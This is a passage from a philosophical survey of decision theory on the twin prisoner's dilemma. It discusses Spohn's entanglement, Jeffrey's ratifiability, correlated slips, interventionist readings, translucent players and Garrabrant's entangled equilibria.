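These results agree with what Spohn wrote about the prisoner's dilemma in 2003. He drew a double arrow between the two players' decision nodes and granted that, without it, mutual defection would be the only rational solution. He also considered a one-way case in which only Bob tries to influence Ann by deciding early, and concluded that Ann would defect anyway because she has interests of her own. Unlike Ann, who can learn of Bob's decision and still make her own, a late copy starts out with the decision already made.

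### Entangled players

Ordinary players have no copying machine to connect their decisions, so Spohn relies on what he calls entanglement, in which each player's mental set-up has influenced the other's. The double arrow in his graph stands for this mutual influence. Causal graphs normally cannot contain such loops, so he asks us to think of the two decision nodes as extended in time, with influence passing back and forth between them. Each player can then maintain the entanglement and cooperate, or break it and defect.

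Whether this lets a player's present decision make a difference again depends on timing. Suppose we divide the extended nodes into earlier and later stages. The prisoners' interactions before their arrest can influence what each decides in her cell, but neither's decision there can influence the other. If a prisoner decides only in her cell, their shared history is a common cause of both decisions, as in Eells's graph, and she should defect. Entanglement helps her only if she decided while they could still influence each other and is now carrying out that decision.

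Spohn requires less than this, since he thinks the players should regard their decisions as entangled even if they have never communicated. His reason is that this is the only way each can maximise her conditional expected utility. In a dialogue he wrote to test his view, a sceptic called "opposing wisdom" objects that the players seem to be choosing their beliefs for the sake of the payoff. Spohn's spokesman denies this and says they simply believe in their common rationality, which has consequences. But that belief leads them to expect cooperation only if cooperating is rational, which is the point in dispute.

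The later manuscript describes entanglement more abstractly. Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus assign a probability to every combination of the players' mental set-ups, and a fixed "rational law" determines which act follows from each set-up. The players choose neither the law nor their set-ups. Each can only ask whether she is content with her part in the resulting distribution. This is the test for a dependency equilibrium, applied to set-ups instead of acts. For exact twins, a distribution passes only if both cooperate with certainty.

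This model shows which set-up a twin should be glad to have, but it does less to show why she should do what that set-up leads to once she has it. Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus say that players remain able to deviate from the law, though only to their detriment. It is doubtful that deviating would be to her detriment in the prisoner's dilemma, because if the copy's act depends on its own set-up and she alone deviates, she gets 3 instead of 2.

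### Objections

The 2012 argument has had few direct replies, and Spohn himself raised the most searching objections. The MaRDI portal, a catalogue of mathematical research, lists five later works in its entry for *Reversing 30 years of discussion*. One of them, Stern's *Decision and Intervention* (2019), concerns whether agents should see their own acts as interventions, which would cut the arrows leading into those acts. Another, by Zhanglyu Li and Frank Zenker, argues that Newcomb's problem is not a real dilemma. In the abstract, reproduced in ICFO's *New publication in Synthese*, they count allowing backward causation among the failed solutions, but Spohn's graphs don't require it. *The philosopher's paradox*, which is sympathetic to one-boxing, mentions several earlier defences in a footnote and calls only Spohn's reasoning directly relevant to its own argument.

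In the usual story, the agent hears about Newcomb's boxes only when she is standing in front of them, so her decision seems to come too late to influence the prediction. Spohn replies that she may have been committed to taking one box all along and may discover this by deliberating. He suggests that people can be decided on something without ever having thought about it, just as they can believe there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having thought about it. The predictor need only have observed that she is generally rational. Spohn admits that this may be the weak part of his account of Newcomb's problem.

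The comparison with beliefs gives Spohn's argument little support. The belief about polar bears follows from people's other beliefs about bears and Africa, but a commitment to one box would have to follow from the agent's rationality, and two-boxers deny that it does. If they are right, a predictor who observes her rationality should leave the opaque box empty. Spohn also says that an agent can choose when to decide and does best to decide early. However, he takes the time of the decision as given in his graphs, and someone already in front of the boxes can no longer decide earlier.

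If the reply succeeds, it covers most of the copies that philosophers imagine. Suppose someone copied an adult last night. If she has been committed to cooperating since she became rational, she was already committed when she was copied, so her case belongs in the first row of the table. But identical twins separated at birth would still have to defect.

A related worry is that the account presupposes an unusual power of commitment. For Spohn, being decided includes intending not to reconsider. He allows that people change their minds, as when a woman sincerely promises to marry and two weeks later no longer wants to. But from her own point of view, an agent cannot plan to decide the same matter twice, because if she expects a second decision, the first has settled nothing. In the toxin puzzle, she needs no outside device, such as a friend with orders to give the $10,000 back if she fails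 to drink. If she sees that it is rational to be committed, only weakness of will can stop her. Newcomb's problem takes very little willpower and the toxin takes some, but Ulysses needed ropes because no human will could resist the Sirens.

Spohn's sceptic answers that the person at noon would still be better off not drinking the toxin. Spohn accepts that someone who decides at noon maximises expected utility by refusing it. But he claims that the drinker also maximises expected utility, through an earlier decision, and does better overall. This defence is reasonable in the toxin puzzle, where the same person makes the commitment and collects the reward.

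In the prisoner's dilemma, the reward for one player's commitment comes from the other player's commitment. When the sceptic asks why a player should not break the entanglement, Spohn's spokesman calls this the "hardest question of all" and concedes that a player who breaks it seems to harm only her partner. He suggests that there may be joint commitments that are irrational for an individual to violate, but does not explain why. Although Spohn had called anything but cooperation irrational a few pages earlier, the spokesman then retreats to the claim that cooperation is one rational option in a single round. He thinks this is enough to stop the argument for defecting throughout a repeated game.

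One might also suspect that Spohn's theory is evidential decision theory under a different name. He answers with a hypothetical case in which a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. If a person already has the desire, Spohn advises her to smoke, since abstaining would not remove the gene. If the desire itself caused cancer, he would advise her neither to smoke nor to want to. Similarly, when the twins' copying came first and a player is unsure of her own inclinations, simple evidential reasoning can still favour cooperation, but she should defect by Spohn's definitions. His theory therefore differs from simple evidential decision theory. Whether it is still causal decision theory depends on whether that theory covers only acts or also the effects of deciding.

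Spohn has no general decision rule for reflexive graphs. "I don't know, and I think nobody knows," he writes of what it would be. He expects it to work backwards from the last decision node, but adds that the gap does not affect his two examples. Each has one decision and one act, so the ordinary rule is enough once he has removed the decision node. The ordinary rule is also enough for a player whose copy inherits her decision. But the 2012 definitions allow no double arrows, so they do not cover two entangled players who are each still deciding.

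## Ratifiability and two related causal proposals

Like Spohn, Richard Jeffrey distinguished between deciding on an act and performing it, but he used the distinction to support the act that causal theorists recommend. In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), he proposed that an agent should choose only ratifiable acts. An act is ratifiable if, supposing the agent has decided on it, performing it has at least as much expected utility as performing any other option.

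The book's first edition (1965) had set out a form of evidential decision theory that uses no causal concepts. According to *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms, 1990), cases like Newcomb's problem convinced Jeffrey that conditional expected utility sometimes favours the wrong act. He hoped that the new test would exclude such acts without bringing causation into the theory. One-boxing fails the test, because an agent who has decided on it would still gain $1,000 by taking the second box, while two-boxing passes.

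### The test applied to a copy

Let *a* now be the probability that the copy's act matches the player's decision. Suppose also that her decision screens off her performance from the copy's act. Her expected payoffs are then:

| | She then cooperates | She then defects |
|---|---|---|
| **She has decided to cooperate** | 2*a* | 1 + 2*a* |
| **She has decided to defect** | 2 − 2*a* | 3 − 2*a* |

Defecting is better by 1 in both rows, so only defection is ratifiable, however good the copy is. With a perfect copy, a player who has decided to cooperate is confident that the copy will cooperate too, so she expects 2 if she carries out her decision and 3 if she defects instead.

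Simple evidential reasoning compares the two cells in which the player does what she decided to do, the top left and the bottom right, so it favours cooperation when *a* exceeds 3/4. Spohn makes the same comparison when the player's decision influences the copy. Jeffrey's test compares only cells in the same row, so it rejects cooperation even when the copy inherits the player's decision, which is Spohn's most favourable case.

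### A copy that shares slips

The screening assumption can fail if people sometimes do something other than what they decided. Skyrms credits Bas van Fraassen with a case of this kind, a prisoner's dilemma against a clone, and says that Jeffrey reported it in the 1983 edition. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (Armendt 1988) also credits van Fraassen and describes the case. Each prisoner thinks that either of them might choose one act and perform the other, and that their slips tend to occur together although neither slip causes the other.

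Suppose the twins always make the same decision, and whenever one slips and does the opposite, so does the other. A player who has decided to cooperate gets 2 if she cooperates but only 1 if she slips and defects, because her twin defects too. A player who has decided to defect gets 1 if she defects and 2 if she slips and cooperates. Cooperation is now the only ratifiable act.

The slips need not match perfectly. Let *s* be the probability that the copy slips if the player does, and suppose that the copy almost never slips alone. If the player has decided to cooperate, cooperating is worth about 2 and defecting 3 − 2*s*. If the player has decided to defect, defecting is worth about 1 and cooperating 2*s*. Cooperation is therefore ratifiable when *s* is at least 1/2, and defection when *s* is at most 1/2. Such slips would also give a concrete meaning to the sequence of distributions that makes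 cooperating with certainty a dependency equilibrium, since joint defections are much more likely than lone ones in those distributions.

A causal theorist can consistently believe that slips are correlated, because they may have a common cause, such as a nervous disorder that the copying reproduced. The correlation remains even if the player knows her own beliefs and desires, because a slip does not result from them. Armendt uses the case against Eells's argument that self-knowledge makes evidential and causal decision theory agree.

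Eells and Elliott Sober replied that the direction of a slip should be random. If an agent thinks that her act will conform to the correlation no matter how she deliberates, she has no reason to consult a theory of rational choice. Armendt accepts this for the extreme case but points out that slips can be correlated without being frequent. In his example, an agent believes that space aliens influence a random 1% of her choices, but she still has good reason to deliberate because her deliberation settles the other 99%.

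Armendt is right that the case is coherent, but it gives a causal theorist no reason to cooperate, and Armendt thinks that the player should defect. Defecting has a low value in the first row because players who defect by accident do so at the same time as their copies. A player who defects on purpose has not defected by accident, so she has no evidence that her copy has. If she has changed her mind, she has made a new decision, and the test has to start again from that decision.

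Skyrms's precise definition of ratifiability avoids the problem. He separates the agent's acts from the states of the world that she cannot influence. To test an act, he compares it with its alternatives, using for all of them the states' probabilities conditional on the tested act. Cooperation then fails the test even if the copy shares every slip. But the agent needs causal judgement to know which states she cannot influence, so the test no longer avoids relying on causation. Skyrms concludes that an agent who can make this distinction might as well maximise causal expected utility directly.

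### Jeffrey's second thoughts

In his later chapter *Decision*, Jeffrey wrote that ratifiability "proved to break down in certain cases". He cites page 20 of a 1990 printing of his book. Armendt cites the same page of the 1983 edition for van Fraassen's example, so that example is probably one of the cases Jeffrey meant. Spohn remarks that Jeffrey changed his mind several times. Jeffrey at first accepted Newcomb's problem as a decision problem and two-boxing as its solution, and he revised the idea of ratifiability twice. Slezak (2005) reports in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion* that by 2004 Jeffrey no longer thought Newcomb's problem was a genuine decision problem.

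Jeffrey's reason applies to imperfect copies too. While an agent makes up her mind, the probabilities of her acts change. But in an ordinary decision, the probability of each outcome given each act stays the same, so she can use those probabilities to choose. Jeffrey argues that a Newcomb problem fixes too many probabilities for this to be possible.

Suppose a player thinks that the copy will cooperate with probability 0.9 if she does and 0.1 if she doesn't, and that her own act is equally predictable from the copy's. By Jeffrey's formula, these numbers are consistent only if she gives her own cooperation a probability of 1/2. If she leans towards either act, at least one of the numbers has to change.

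Jeffrey discusses two like-minded prisoners, Alma and Boris, in response to Douglas Hofstadter, who had argued that people who reason alike should cooperate. According to Jeffrey, the probability of each act given the underlying trait that moves them both stays fixed as Alma deliberates. The trusting and wary pairs described earlier work this way. As a player becomes surer that she is the trusting kind, her act gives her less evidence about her copy. Jeffrey does not infer that Alma should do whatever a causal theorist recommends. He thinks she is trying to discover what is already moving her, which is different from choosing.

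This argument does not cover exact copies. Jeffrey grants that if the correlation in Newcomb's problem were perfect, one-boxing would remain preferable "up to the very moment of decision", but he finds such a correlation very hard to believe. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, perfect correlation is part of the description of the case. Someone who accepts that description can reject Jeffrey's diagnosis, but still has to decide what to do.

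### Ratifiability for every player

In a game, the states that a player cannot influence are the other player's acts. In the notation used earlier for equilibria, Skyrms's definition then says that an act *a* is ratifiable if, for every alternative *a*′,

Σ *p*(*b* | *a*) *u*(*a*, *b*) ≥ Σ *p*(*b* | *a*) *u*(*a*′, *b*).

This is the inequality that defines a correlated equilibrium. If both players share a joint distribution in which every act with positive probability is ratifiable for its player, that distribution is a correlated equilibrium. Cooperation has zero probability in every correlated equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, which leaves only defection. Dependency equilibria allow cooperation because they satisfy Spohn's inequality instead.

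Skyrms found the same idea in an argument that Aumann published in 1987, apparently without knowing of the philosophers' discussion. Aumann's players each receive some private information, update their beliefs and choose the best act. Before the information arrives, a player may not know which act she will choose. But if she knows that she will choose in this way, and how she will break ties, she can be sure the act will be ratifiable. If the players also start with the same probabilities, they are in a correlated equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium if they already know what they will do.

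In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable, so an agent who knows that she will maximise causal expected utility must give one-boxing a probability of zero from the start. Likewise, a player in the twin prisoner's dilemma who knows this about herself is certain in advance that she will defect, so the probability of the copy's act given her cooperation is undefined. The evidential argument for cooperation requires that probability, so she cannot use it unless she has fallback beliefs of the kind Spohn uses.

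It is less clear that a rational act has to be ratifiable. Armendt discusses an example by Eells and William Harper in which a reliable predictor has forecast whether the agent will choose option C:

| | Predictor forecast C | Predictor did not forecast C |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 5 | 1 |
| **B** | 2 | 3 |
| **C** | 4 | 2 |

Only B is ratifiable. An agent who has decided on A will expect the predictor not to have forecast C, so she would rather do B. An agent who has decided on C would rather do A. But if an agent starts out thinking that the predictor probably forecast C, causal expected utility favours A. Eells and Harper choose B, while Armendt chooses A and regards ratifiability as a flawed criterion. This dispute does not affect the twin prisoner's dilemma, because defection has the higher causal expected utility whatever the player believes.

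### Intervention or ordinary effect

Causal and evidential theorists might not disagree about rational choice at all. In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek traced much of the dispute to the difference between conditioning on an event and conditioning on an action that brings the event about. Both sides can maximise conditional expected utility, and in a passage that Stern quotes, Glymour and Meek attribute the disagreement to "a substantive difference about the causal processes at work" when someone decides. The causal theorist thinks that an intervention from outside the causal graph sets the act, while the evidential theorist thinks that the act is an ordinary effect within the graph.

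If a twin's act is an ordinary effect of the make-up she shares with her copy, it is evidence about the copy. In the earlier example of trusting and wary pairs, a player who does not know whether she is trusting or wary then expects 1.81 from cooperating and 1.19 from defecting. If her act is instead an intervention, the arrow from the make-up to her act disappears. The copy then cooperates with probability 1/2 whatever she does, so she expects 1 from cooperating and 2 from defecting.

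A player may also be unsure whether she is intervening. Suppose that an exact copy makes the same choice as her unless her act is an intervention, and that the probability of an intervention is the same whichever act she chooses. Compared with defecting, cooperating raises her payoff by 1 if she is not intervening and lowers it by 1 if she is, so she should cooperate if the probability of an intervention is below 1/2.

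Stern notes that Glymour and Meek take no stand on which way agents should think of themselves. Hitchcock, in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, concludes from their work that causal decision theory should be understood in terms of interventions, and extends their analysis. Spohn considers his own 1970s theory very close to theirs.

Experiments show what it would take for an act to be an intervention. In an example from *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, people normally do something out of concern for their health, but an experimenter pays the treatment group to do it. The payment is independent of their concern for their health, so in that group the act is no longer evidence of such concern. For a twin's decision to be an intervention, it would likewise have to be independent of the make-up she shares with her copy.

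Schwarz objects that an agent in Newcomb's problem can hardly think of her decision as an intervention, because she should be confident that the predictor foresaw whatever she decides. The objection is at least as strong for exact twins. If something outside the player's make-up had fixed her decision, she would have no reason to expect the copy to match it, yet she is certain that it will. A causal theorist can answer that treating the act as an intervention is only a way of calculating what difference it makes, and implies nothing about the act's origin. But then the two sides would agree about the causal facts and disagree about which calculation should guide choice, which is the normative disagreement that Glymour and Meek had tried to explain away.

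A third reading places the intervention earlier in the causal chain. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) consider artificial agents with identical source code, which determines each agent's policy. Intervening on one agent's act again favours defection, and conditioning on it favours cooperation.

One could also intervene on the policy. On a physical understanding of causation, this changes how the code compiles for one agent but does not affect the twin. On what MacDermott and colleagues call a logical understanding, it changes how the code compiles everywhere, including for the twin, so cooperation yields 2 instead of 1. Functional decision theory, a rival to both causal and evidential decision theory, uses the logical version. A causal theorist who recognises only physical influence will not accept this version,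 since neither agent physically influences the other.

### Players who can see a change of plan

Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, justify cooperation by ordinary physical influence. Their players are translucent: a player who changes her plan may reveal the change in time for the other to respond. In their example, two firms are each deciding whether to sue the other, and the decision may leak because each firm must discuss it with its board. A firm gets a small reward for suing but suffers a large penalty if it is sued. If each firm expects the other to sue on learning that it plans to sue, even a small chance of a leak can keep both from suing.

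Suppose both twins plan to cooperate, and that if one switches to defecting, the other notices with probability *d* and defects too. Cooperating is worth 2. Defecting is worth 3(1 − *d*) + *d*, or 3 − 2*d*, so cooperation is at least as good when *d* is at least 1/2. The threshold is the same as for slips, because a twin gains twice as much from the other's cooperation as from defecting.

The player may also doubt that the other player plans to cooperate. If the probability that the other plans to cooperate is *β*, a result in *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) implies that cooperation is better when *dβ* exceeds 1/2. At *β* = 0.8, for example, *d* must exceed 0.625. If *β* is 1/2 or less, cooperation is not better even when detection is certain.

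A causal theorist can accept this reasoning without revising her theory, because a change of plan has a real effect on the other player. But the twins' likeness matters only because a copy might be unusually good at reading the player's face. If the twins sit in sealed rooms, *d* is zero and both should defect. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people in anonymous experiments cooperate partly because they carry over beliefs from everyday life, where others can often tell what they intend. They concede that such beliefs are "arguably inappropriate" in the laboratory.

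As evidence, they cite an experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky in which 90% of people defected when they knew the other player's choice, but only 63% did when they didn't. Translucency explains the difference, since the other player can no longer react once their choice is known. Evidential reasoning explains it equally well, because a player's own act is not evidence about a choice the player already knows.

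A player who can still change her act after detecting the other's does best by defecting, whether she has detected cooperation or defection. She sticks to cooperation only if she fears that the other will detect her switch in turn. Halpern and Pass represent only a player's beliefs about the final outcome if she switched, rather than each reaction along the way, because any reaction might itself be detected and provoke another.

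The formal theory allows any such beliefs, and Halpern and Pass say that Spohn's dependency equilibria are perhaps the closest idea to it. If players are rational and believe that the others would remain rational after a switch, the theory repeatedly applies one test, which excludes a strategy only if its best possible payoff is below another strategy's worst. Defection passes this test, and so does cooperation, because cooperation can yield 2 and defection can yield as little as 1. If the players instead believe that a switch would leave the others' strategies and beliefs unchanged, the theory gives the standard result, which is defection.

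### Entangled equilibria

Scott Garrabrant's *Entangled Equilibria and the Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* contains a similar idea for agents who are not causal decision theorists. Each player has a probability of cooperating and an expectation about how much the other's probability would change if she changed her own slightly. In an entangled equilibrium, neither player can expect to gain by any small change, given the other's expected response.

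With the standard payoffs, a player who cooperates with probability *x* against one who cooperates with probability *y* has an expected payoff of 1 + 2*y* − *x*. If she expects *y* to rise by *k* times any increase in *x*, raising *x* increases her expected payoff when *k* exceeds 1/2. If *k* is always above 1/2 for both players, the only equilibrium is for both to cooperate with certainty. Garrabrant attributes the expected response to the similarity of the players' decision procedures and does not claim that one player's choice causes the other's.

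Garrabrant asked readers whether the concept already existed. Spohn's dependency equilibrium is close but not the same. Spohn compares whole acts and lets the players' acts be correlated, whereas Garrabrant gives each player a separate probability and considers only small changes to it.

One of Garrabrant's examples shows that the results can differ. He supposes that each player expects a weaker response the further apart their probabilities are, and that the two players use slightly different formulas. In one of the resulting equilibria, the first player cooperates with probability about 0.71 and the second always defects. The first player's expected payoff is only about 0.29, although she could guarantee herself 1 by defecting. No dependency equilibrium can give a player less than this guaranteed payoff. Garrabrant's definition allows this outcome because the first player expects that if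 she cooperated less, the other would too, even though the other's probability of cooperating is already zero.
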